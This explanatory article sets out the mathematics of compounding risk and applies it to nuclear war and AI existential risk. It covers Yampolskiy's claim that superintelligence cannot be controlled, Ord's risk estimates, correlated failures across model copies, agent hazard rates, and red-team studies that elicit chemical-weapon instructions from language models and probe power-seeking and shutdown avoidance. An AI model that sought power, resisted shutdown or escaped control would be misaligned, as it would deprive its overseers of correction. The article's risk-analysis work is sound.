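# Compounding risk: when small chances of AI failure add up to near certainty

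## How a small repeated chance of failure adds up

Compounding risk is the way a small chance of failure adds up over many uses or many years. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given day will almost certainly get through a week, but it has only about one chance in forty of getting through ten years. Engineers and insurers routinely rely on this arithmetic. Writers on artificial intelligence and on human extinction use it to argue that a low risk per year, or per use, is still too high when the possible failure is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

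The mathematics is elementary and nobody disputes it. The disputes are about whether its conditions hold for AI, or for humanity as a whole.

### The formula

Let p be the per-period risk, which is the chance of failure in one period, given that no failure has happened before. A period can be any repeating unit. It might be a single query for a chatbot or a year for nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord states existential risk per century.

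The chance of getting through one period is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. That last quantity is the survival probability. Since a system either survives all n periods or fails at least once, the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one failure over the whole stretch, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Periods are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances of failure in another. The risk measured for a single period then still applies after any number of safe ones, so one number can be used for every period.

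When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) and the cumulative risk is close to 1 − e^(−pn). This approximation depends only on the product pn, so a hundred years at 1% a year carries about the same risk as a thousand years at 0.1% a year, or a million uses at one in a million per use. Setting e^(−pn) equal to one half shows that the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 0.69/p periods.

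The product np is also the expected number of failures. People sometimes mistake it for the cumulative risk, which makes little difference while np is small (an np of 0.1 corresponds to a cumulative risk of 9.5%). At np = 1 the difference is large. Runs average one failure each, but because some have two or three and others have none, the chance of at least one failure in a run is only 63%.

If the risk of failure is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 years, 63% over 1,000 years, and 99.3% over 5,000 years. It reaches 50% after about 693 years.

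Running the same calculation backwards shows how demanding a safety target can be. To keep the cumulative risk under 1% over a million uses, p can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000), which is about one in a hundred million. But in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically test a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service handle billions a day. At one failure in a hundred million, a billion queries would produce ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%.

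Real queries do not all carry the same risk, so Jones and colleagues use the general form of the formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Each pᵢ is the chance that one answer to query i shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas. For small chances, the sum of the pᵢ replaces np. Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high pᵢ, and a modest test set can easily contain none of them.

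For any p above zero, however small, the cumulative risk tends to 1 as n grows without limit. This causes trouble in arguments about extinction because the risk over any particular period can still be tiny. At one in a billion per year, failure is certain in the limit, but the cumulative risk is only one in a million over the next thousand years and takes about 690 million years to reach 50%. The claim that failure will happen eventually requires only that p stays above zero, but the claim that it will probably happen this century requires an argument that p is about 0.7% a year or more.

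### Hazard rate, and a precedent from nuclear war

Reliability engineers usually treat time as continuous rather than divided into separate periods. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* sets out this approach. The survival function S(t), which engineers call the reliability function, is the chance of lasting beyond time t. The hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), is the rate of failure at time t among systems that have not yet failed.

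A system with a 0.1% risk of failure each year still has a 0.1% risk in year 1,001 if it has not failed by then. The chance today that its first failure will fall in that year is only about 0.04%, because the system will probably have failed earlier.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the survival function decays exponentially as e^(−λt), and the expected remaining lifetime is always 1/λ. A system that has run safely for a thousand years has the same prospects as a new one, because it has not worn out and its operators have learned nothing that makes it safer. Humans do not fit this model, because their hazard rate climbs steeply with age, but species come closer. Sandberg cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that extinction rates stay roughly constant within families of organisms, though in one group of marine fossils the rate about doubled as species aged from one million to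 forty million years. The constant-hazard model is a reasonable default when nobody knows whether the risk will rise or fall, and its best-known use in this area came about more or less for that reason.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who helped invent public-key cryptography, has long argued that people fail to add up the risk of nuclear deterrence over time. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for a study the US Congress ordered, he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of such a war within a century is 63%.

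Hellman estimates the annual risk of nuclear war at about 1% by ruling out higher and lower figures. At 10% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war through sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than one in 500, so 10% looks too high. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war, which Hellman finds too optimistic. That leaves 1% as an order of magnitude, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Hellman knows that the risk has varied widely, peaking in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But nobody can predict when the next such crisis will come, so he considers a constant rate reasonable and perhaps the only model available.

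The upper bound is firmer than the lower one. Sixty peaceful years count heavily against an annual risk of 10%, but they would have a 55% chance of occurring at 1% and a 94% chance at 0.1%, so the record cannot rule out the lower figure. Hellman's judgement is that 0.1% is too low, and most of the roughly 1,000 people in informal polls agreed. The range also matters, because over a century a risk of 0.3% a year compounds to 26%, and a risk of 3% a year compounds to 95%. Hellman replies that even 0.1% a year would be unacceptable, because it adds up to almost 10% in a hundred years.

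### The argument for AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a blunt version of this argument about AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security": "Every security system will eventually fail." (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) The paper adds that a system that has not failed yet will fail given enough time. As historical evidence, it cites thieves who picked locks, prisoners who escaped from the most secure prisons, and hackers who broke cryptographic protocols, and it lists AI failures from 1959 to 2016.

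Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but safety for a superintelligent system, one that outperforms humans in every domain, has to prevent every failure, because a single one might leave nobody able to fix it. Yampolskiy (2022) concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that making it safer is not enough when human existence is at stake.

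In interviews, Roman Yampolskiy explicitly includes time in the argument. In June 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked him how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy asked over what timeframe, and the host said a hundred years. Yampolskiy then asked what the chances are that the most complex software ever written would have no bugs on the first try and continue to have none for a century or more. He still held this view in September 2026, when he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which could never fail even once, however capable the AI became, however much it rewrote itself and whoever attacked it. The phrase is a play on the perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible.

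The "theorem" generalizes from examples that were chosen because they were failures. Even if it is true, it only describes what happens as time goes to infinity, and "just wait longer" doesn't specify how long. The comparison with perpetual motion is also stronger than the formula supports. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine from the start, but a system with a low enough p can run for a century at negligible risk, even if it would eventually fail given unlimited time.

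Yampolskiy seems to rely mostly on a separate belief, that nobody has any method for controlling a superintelligence. If so, p is large from the start and compounding adds little. He came close to saying this on The Great Simplification. Asked about his well-known 99% estimate of extinction, he answered that the figure just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and that no property of a model corresponds to each nine. In an undated interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host put the figure at 99.99% and asked why it was not 100%. Yampolskiy answered that his arguments might contain a mistake and that people might decide not to build superintelligence, neither of which is a per-period risk.

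### Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

The strongest part of Yampolskiy's argument is his distinction between failures that allow another try and failures that do not. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when somebody hacks an account, the owner gets a new password and moves on.

When failures can be repaired, the expected number of failures matters more than the chance of at least one. Total harm grows with np, the number of failures expected in n uses that each fail with probability p, and each repair is a chance to lower p. A chatbot that gives ten dangerous answers a day is almost certain to have failed by the first evening, but its developer wants to know how much harm the ten answers do and how to reduce them to five. The chance of at least one failure matters most when a failure is unrecoverable, because there is then no second failure and no repair to learn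 from.

In an argument about extinction, p has to be the chance of an unrecoverable failure, which may be far lower than the chance of any failure. Sandberg's simplest model separates the rate of disasters, λ, from the probability q that each one ends humanity. The probability that humanity survives to time t is then e^(−qλt). A long history of hacked systems and misbehaving software is evidence that λ is high, but it gives very little information about q.

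Yampolskiy and Spellchecker in effect set q close to 1 for superintelligence, because they treat control as all or nothing. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a chatbot doing something unintended to a system killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is in proportion to what a system can do, so today's failures are small only because today's systems are limited. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future systems, and the timeline of past failures cannot confirm it because humanity survived every failure on it.

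### Nines of reliability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) accept that no real system reaches zero risk, but write that existential failures "cannot be tolerated even once". They recommend continually reducing the risk and measure progress in "nines of reliability". A system with failure probability p has −log₁₀(p) nines, so a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes follow a Poisson process, in which independent events arrive at a constant rate, each added nine cuts the rate tenfold and makes civilization last ten times longer on average.

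| Nines per year | Risk per year | Average wait for failure | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 99.997% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 years | 63% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9.5% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that extra nines do not have steeply diminishing returns, but whether this is true depends on how the benefit is measured. The average wait for a failure grows tenfold with each added nine, without limit. The risk over a century falls by more than 50 percentage points between two nines and three, by 8.5 between three and four, and by less than one between four and five. A government that plans for the next hundred years therefore has little reason to spend much on the fifth nine, while someone who gives full weight to every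 future generation has a very strong reason to do so.

They introduce the Poisson process with the word "simplistically", and the caution is fair. The single-rate formula, and every row of the table, takes three things for granted:

1. Independent failures. What happens in one period, or to one copy of a system, does not change the chances in another.
2. A known rate. Someone has a value for p that rests on more than a guess, and for unrecoverable failures it has to come from something other than counting past cases.
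3. A rate that does not fall. Period n is as dangerous as the first, whatever people have learned or built in between.

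## When failures are linked or the failure rate is unknown

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails that year is 63%. If instead the only possible cause of failure is a single fault that all the copies share, that chance drops to 0.1%, but all 1,000 copies would fail together. The expected number of failed copies that year is one in both cases.

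### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers call this common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. They worry about it because it can disable a component and its backups together. If ten pumps each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If just 1% of each pump's failures come from a cause that hits every pump, the chance is about one in 10,000, so assuming independence would understate it by a factor of 10¹⁶.

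A little linkage has just as uneven an effect in the AI example. If a tenth of each copy's risk comes from the shared fault and the rest is independent, the chance of at least one failure falls only from 63% to 59%. The chance that all 1,000 copies fail in the same year rises from 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ to one in 10,000.

Whether linked failures are better or worse than independent ones depends on how much harm one failure does. If operators can repair one broken copy but could not cope with a thousand at once, they should want the copies to fail independently, even though the chance of at least one failure is then 63%. If a single failing copy could cause an existential catastrophe, as Yampolskiy believes of superintelligence, they should prefer a shared fault, because it keeps that chance at 0.1% and the other 999 failures would hardly matter. Anyone who calculates a high cumulative risk by counting copies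 is assuming that the copies fail independently.

The assumption that failures are independent is hard to defend for copies of one model, since it doesn't hold even for separate human teams. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI models to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper argues that the problem is worse when one model does all three jobs, because a kind of vulnerability it misses when writing code is one it will probably also miss when looking for attacks.

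*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same point about teams of AI agents. Agents built on one base model can all fail on the same input, and if they share a misconception from their training data, adding more of them to a debate can entrench it. Buying models from several companies reduces this risk less than it would if the models failed independently. Research reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that language models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so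 one fault can affect several sectors at once.

This evidence is about wrong answers and software flaws. It doesn't show what share of serious failures would have a common cause, which we need to know for the calculation. But it does rule out treating a million copies of one model as a million independent chances of disaster. If nearly all the risk comes from shared faults, n should count distinct models rather than copies.

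### A rate that nobody knows

A shared fault can link failures across years as well as across copies. A design with a hidden flaw in its first year probably still has it in its fiftieth, so a forecaster who doesn't know whether the flaw exists can't treat the years as independent.

Suppose there are even odds that a system never fails or that it fails at 2% a year. The average is 1% a year, and it is tempting to put 1% into the formula. That gives the wrong answer:

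| Years | Cumulative risk at a known 1% a year | Cumulative risk with even odds of 0% and 2% | Risk in the next year, given no failure so far (even odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 99.3% | just under 50% | 0.00008% |

The 43% is the average of 0%, for the system that never fails, and 87%, for the one that has a 2% chance of failing each year. The total can't pass 50% over any length of time, because there is a 50% chance that the system is the one that never fails.

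The last column shows why the results of the two calculations increasingly differ. Survival is evidence of a low failure rate. A system with a 2% annual risk has only a 13% chance of lasting a century, so if a century passes without a failure, the probability that the system is the dangerous kind falls from one in two to about one in nine. The formula with a fixed 1% rate doesn't account for this evidence.

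The survival probability (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, so its average over several possible values of p is at least as high as its value at the average p. For a given average, uncertainty about a constant rate can therefore only lower the cumulative risk, and using the average p can only overstate it. The difference is trivial over ten years but huge over centuries.

None of this makes the system safer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom survives, the longer an observer should expect it to continue to last, because its survival is evidence of a longer half-life, but the atom is as unstable as before.

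It is a mistake to compound a forecast, such as a 5% chance of nuclear war next year, as though it were a known probability like that of a fair coin, which stays the same after any number of heads. A forecaster who starts at 5% and then sees forty years of peace should lower the estimate.

How much difference this makes depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the possible rates. One convenient choice is an exponential spread, in which low rates are likelier than high ones: the probability density of a rate λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), where k is the mean. Survival to time t at a given λ has probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the whole spread gives

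∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

Peter Sozou derived this in 1998 to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards as they do. A promised reward may never arrive, and nobody knows the hazard rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the result. After t years without a failure, a forecaster's expected hazard rate should have fallen from k to k/(1 + kt).

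At a known 5% a year, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is 0.6%. If the rate is instead uncertain, with Sozou's spread and the same mean, the chance is 17%. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year implies a 63% risk of war over a century if the rate is known, and 50% if 1% is only the mean. At 3% a year, the top of Hellman's range, the risk drops from 95% to 75% when the rate is uncertain. These odds are still terrible, so the correction does little to strengthen the case for nuclear deterrence.

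Uncertainty about the failure rate can greatly delay the point at which failure becomes nearly certain. With a mean rate of 1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 99% after about 460 years if the rate is known, but only after 9,900 years under Sozou's formula for an unknown rate. Under that formula, the average wait for a failure is infinite, because there is a small chance that the rate is extremely low and the wait extremely long. Ord warns that averages of this kind depend almost entirely on durations far beyond any data, and that medians are safer.

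The same reasoning applies when the only evidence is a run without failures. Ord uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n safe trials the chance of failure on the next one is 1/(n + 2). Sixty years of nuclear deterrence without a war would give 1/62 for the following year, or about 1.6%, which is close to Hellman's figure. Compounding 1.6% over the next century gives a risk of 80%. If the forecaster instead lowers the estimate after each peaceful year, the risk over the century is 62%. Neither figure deserves much trust, because Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of war in the first year.

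Ord shows that the slow decay doesn't depend on the exponential spread. If all rates between zero and some maximum K are equally likely, the long-run chance of survival falls as 1/(Kt). The decay is also slow when the hazard rate is known to rise as a power of time, provided its scale is uncertain in the same way, but not when the hazard rises exponentially. The most important condition is that rates arbitrarily close to zero remain possible. If the forecaster is sure that the rate exceeds some floor above zero, the chance of survival eventually decays exponentially.

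Sozou's and Ord's survival probabilities both still tend to zero. Eventual failure is less than certain only if there is some chance that the failure rate is exactly zero, as in the even-odds example, or that it falls fast enough over time. Yampolskiy's claim that every security system will eventually fail rules out both possibilities. The claim seems right for a bridge, because floods and earthquakes never stop. It is less obvious for a system that could fail only through one specific flaw, because the system may not have that flaw.

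### AI agents and long tasks

There is no record of past catastrophic failures from which to estimate how the hazard rate changes. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, fail often enough for researchers to estimate theirs. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and AI research, and compared their success with how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it.

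Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate per human minute fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. On this model the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while METR measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. Ord suggests that the hazard is constant because a long task is a chain of subtasks, any one of which can make the whole attempt fail, and agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, compared with the 0.4% that a constant rate predicts.

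In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ is the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were mostly near 0.6 for the models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result on 4 February 2026 and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

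The shape makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a great deal away from it:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | Humans (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard makes agents more reliable on very long tasks but less reliable on short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about thirty seconds if κ = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

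A deeper problem with using these curves to infer what happens during a task is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. If each task has its own constant hazard, averaging over all of them produces a curve that looks like a falling hazard, for the same reason that the even-odds system seems to get safer with age. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or METR-style curve, however accurately measured, can rule out that the hazard rises within every task.

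Running the same task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant. If each task has a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a task of a given length is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Two successes are harder to get than one at double the length if hazards fall as the work goes on, and easier if hazards rise. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear signs of a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the runs suggested a rising hazard.

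The evidence for rising hazards is fragile. In METR's later release, nine of ten leading models showed the pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, and neither assumption can be checked with METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a more general reason to be cautious about measuring task length in human minutes. Difficulty for AI models hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

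Hamilton's curve seems best read as describing how success drops off across a mix of tasks, leaving open whether an agent gets safer as it works. The repeated runs show that tasks differ a lot. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task will often fail it again, so retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests.

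These results measure failure at tasks, which usually means only that some work didn't get done. They don't estimate the hazard rate for catastrophes. Even if that rate fell in the way Hamilton describes, the compounding argument would still hold in the long run, because Weibull survival tends to zero for any κ above zero.

### Rates that differ from query to query

Queries to a chatbot also carry unequal risks, but this differs from having an unknown rate. If every query is a fresh draw from the same pool, a safe answer to one doesn't change the odds for the next, and the ordinary formula works with the average p. That average is hard to measure, though, when rare queries contribute most of it. Suppose one query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer and the rest have none. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the dangerous kind 99% of the time, but over a million queries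 the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 99.3%.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures. They estimate each query's own p, which they call its elicitation probability, either from many sampled answers or, with less computation, from the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful sentence. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest values of p, once transformed to −log(−log p), should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

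To test this, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making it. They forecast from small subsets and compared the results with the larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 300. The simpler method also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error. Their method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the instructions a developer might give the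 model.

An estimate that is off by a factor of 20 is still more informative than an ordinary test that finds no failures, which gives no estimate. The larger limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same pool. People who want dangerous answers adapt to the model, and once somebody finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it, so one rare query becomes the common cause of many failures. The experiments also stop at deployments about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

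Broadwater (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using few prompts and many repetitions. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on four models, using the setting that makes answers least random. With the usual three tries per prompt, all four had looked fairly safe, scoring from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 tries, every model got through fewer prompts without a failure. Google's small Gemma model gave harmful answers at a rate of 5,361 per 100,000 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at 1,262. Counting failures to refuse as well raises these rates to 19,504 and 1,715, so the gap between the models depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

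Those rates apply to prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so multiplying them by a chatbot's total traffic would greatly overstate the number of incidents. Broadwater treats the runs as independent but calls this a practical approximation, because runs on the same servers may share faults. If they do, the rates are less certain than they would be with 9,000 independent runs per model.

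## When the risk per period falls

The simple formula also assumes that later periods are as dangerous as the first. Humanity's long-term risk depends heavily on whether that is true. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If that risk recurred every century, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after 3.8 centuries and 84% after ten.

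AI accounts for more than half of the one in six. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord restates the book's estimates for the next hundred years: one in ten for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. Ord gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. Nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had not clearly moved either way. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 podcast episode, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when the book came out.

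*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude. But even if one in six were ten times too high, the cumulative risk would still reach 50% after 41 centuries, only 2% of the time humans have existed. One in six is also a forecast rather than a known rate, so compounding it overstates the cumulative risk, as it does for nuclear war. If the possible rates follow Sozou's exponential distribution and the first century's risk is still one in six, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 67% instead of 84%.

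Ord calls the one-in-six risk "an unsustainable level of risk", meaning that the period of high risk can't last more than a few centuries. Either humanity will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will end the period, and Ord thinks humanity will probably avoid catastrophe. If nothing changes, he expects the risk to rise each century, because technology will keep increasing humanity's power faster than people learn to use it wisely.

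### What the past rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. At a risk of 1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must have been far lower. At 0.1% a century the chance is 14%, and at 0.01% it is 82%, so we can't tell which of those two rates is right from humanity's survival alone.

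One objection is that human survival is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because nobody could look back on a history in which humans had died out. The record of other species doesn't have this problem, because biologists can study extinct species too. Ord notes that mammal species typically last about a million years, which corresponds to a constant extinction risk of about 0.01% a century.

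None of this puts an upper bound on the risks that humans have created since 1945, which Ord thinks outweigh all natural risks combined. He puts the risk in the twentieth century at about one in a hundred. If natural risk is about 0.01% per century, his estimates rise by a factor of 100 and then by a further factor of 17, so a constant rate describes the past badly.

Even natural risk compounds to near certainty if the future is long enough. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving that long, a constant risk could be no higher than about one in 14 million per century. Ord makes a related point in defence of technology, arguing that without it, natural disasters would eventually drive humanity extinct.

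### How fast the risk has to fall

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risk in each century, given survival until then. The chance of surviving every century is the infinite product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite and no single pᵢ equals 1.

The sum has to be finite because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). If the risks add up to s, the chance of surviving them all is at most e^(−s), which shrinks to zero as s grows without limit. A finite sum is enough because the cumulative risk over any stretch can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. If the sum is finite, then from some century onwards the remaining risks add up to less than 1, so anyone who gets that far has some chance of lasting forever. The chance of getting that far is above zero as long as no earlier century is certain to be fatal.

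These bounds put the eventual cumulative risk between 1 − e^(−s) and s. Ord's example starts with a risk of 1% a century and cuts it by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Those risks add up to 10%, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 90.5%. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average.

Starting from one in six, the outcome depends on how the risk falls:

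| Risk in century n | Survival after 10 centuries | Survival after 1,000 centuries | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/6 | 16% | nearly 0% | 0% |
| 1/(6n): 1/6, 1/12, 1/18… | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| 1/(6n²): 1/6, 1/24, 1/54… | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Halves each century: 1/6, 1/12, 1/24… | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the risk halves every century, the first three centuries account for 27 of the 30 percentage points of total risk. When the risk in century n falls as 1/n, the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 30 centuries, but 6% of such civilizations would still survive after a billion years. Catastrophe is certain only over unlimited time, as is the failure of Yampolskiy's security systems. The expected hazard rate in Sozou's formula falls in roughly the same way, so the probability of survival tends to zero there too.

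*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applied the same mathematics to nuclear war more than thirty years before *The Precipice*. If the yearly probability of war falls by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting point. If the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability of war approaches 1 over time.

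If the annual risk of war starts at Hellman's estimate of 1%, cutting it by 5% every year would give an eventual risk of about 18%, and cutting it by 2% would give 39%. If instead the first cut is 10% and each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the annual risk levels off at about 0.36%, so war is still certain in the end. People who work on arms control could easily mistake this path for success, because the risk falls every year.

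One of Sandberg's survival curves shows how risk could fall by a constant proportion each period. If a population grows exponentially while disasters of random size strike it, its risk of extinction falls exponentially. Some simulated populations die out early, but many keep growing more or less forever. The model stops working if disasters grow along with the population or strike every settlement at once, so common-cause failure is a problem here too.

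Ord's term for a future that meets the finite-sum condition is existential security. In the 2024 talk he describes it as a state "where existential risk is low and kept low". A low risk isn't enough if the future has no end, so in the book Ord asks for the risk to keep falling. He compares the total risk to a budget that humanity has to spread over its whole future. If the future has an end, a constant risk can stay within that budget. For example, a risk of one in 100 billion per year adds up to 1% over the billion years that the Earth stays habitable.

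Ord thinks reaching existential security would take decades, and that humanity is still mostly dealing with immediate dangers. Reducing those dangers lowers the first few terms of the sum, while lasting institutions and treaties lower the many later terms. David Thorstad has argued against assuming that risk will fall this far.

### Risks that come once

The century-by-century calculation also treats all risk as recurring. A state risk continues for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while arsenals exist. A transition risk occurs once, during the change from one situation to another. Sandberg plots both on a graph that shows survival probability on a logarithmic scale. A constant state risk appears as a straight line sloping down, which is steeper when the hazard rate is higher. A transition risk appears as a vertical drop. If the transition carries a 10% risk,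 the probability of survival from then on is 0.9 times what it would have been, but the slope doesn't change.

Compounding therefore applies to state risks but mostly not to transition risks. A person who has one operation with a 10% chance of death faces that risk once, so it doesn't compound to 65% over ten years.

Much of Ord's one in ten risk from AI seems to come from the transition to transformative AI, which happens only once. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines partly as AI capable of taking over the world, and called it the "deadline for alignment". If the AI risk applies only in the first century, the other risks must total about 7.4% a century for the first century's total to be one in six. If only those other risks recur, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 58% instead of 84%, and it reaches 50%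 after 7.6 centuries instead of 3.8. The risk is still very high, but a good part of the original result came from repeating the AI transition risk every century.

The distinction also affects when to take a risk. Sandberg points out that the timing of a transition makes no difference to the distant future if waiting changes neither the danger of the transition nor the state risk afterwards. It is better to reduce a state risk early, because the lower rate then applies for longer. A transition that adds risk and removes none is worth putting off, perhaps forever.

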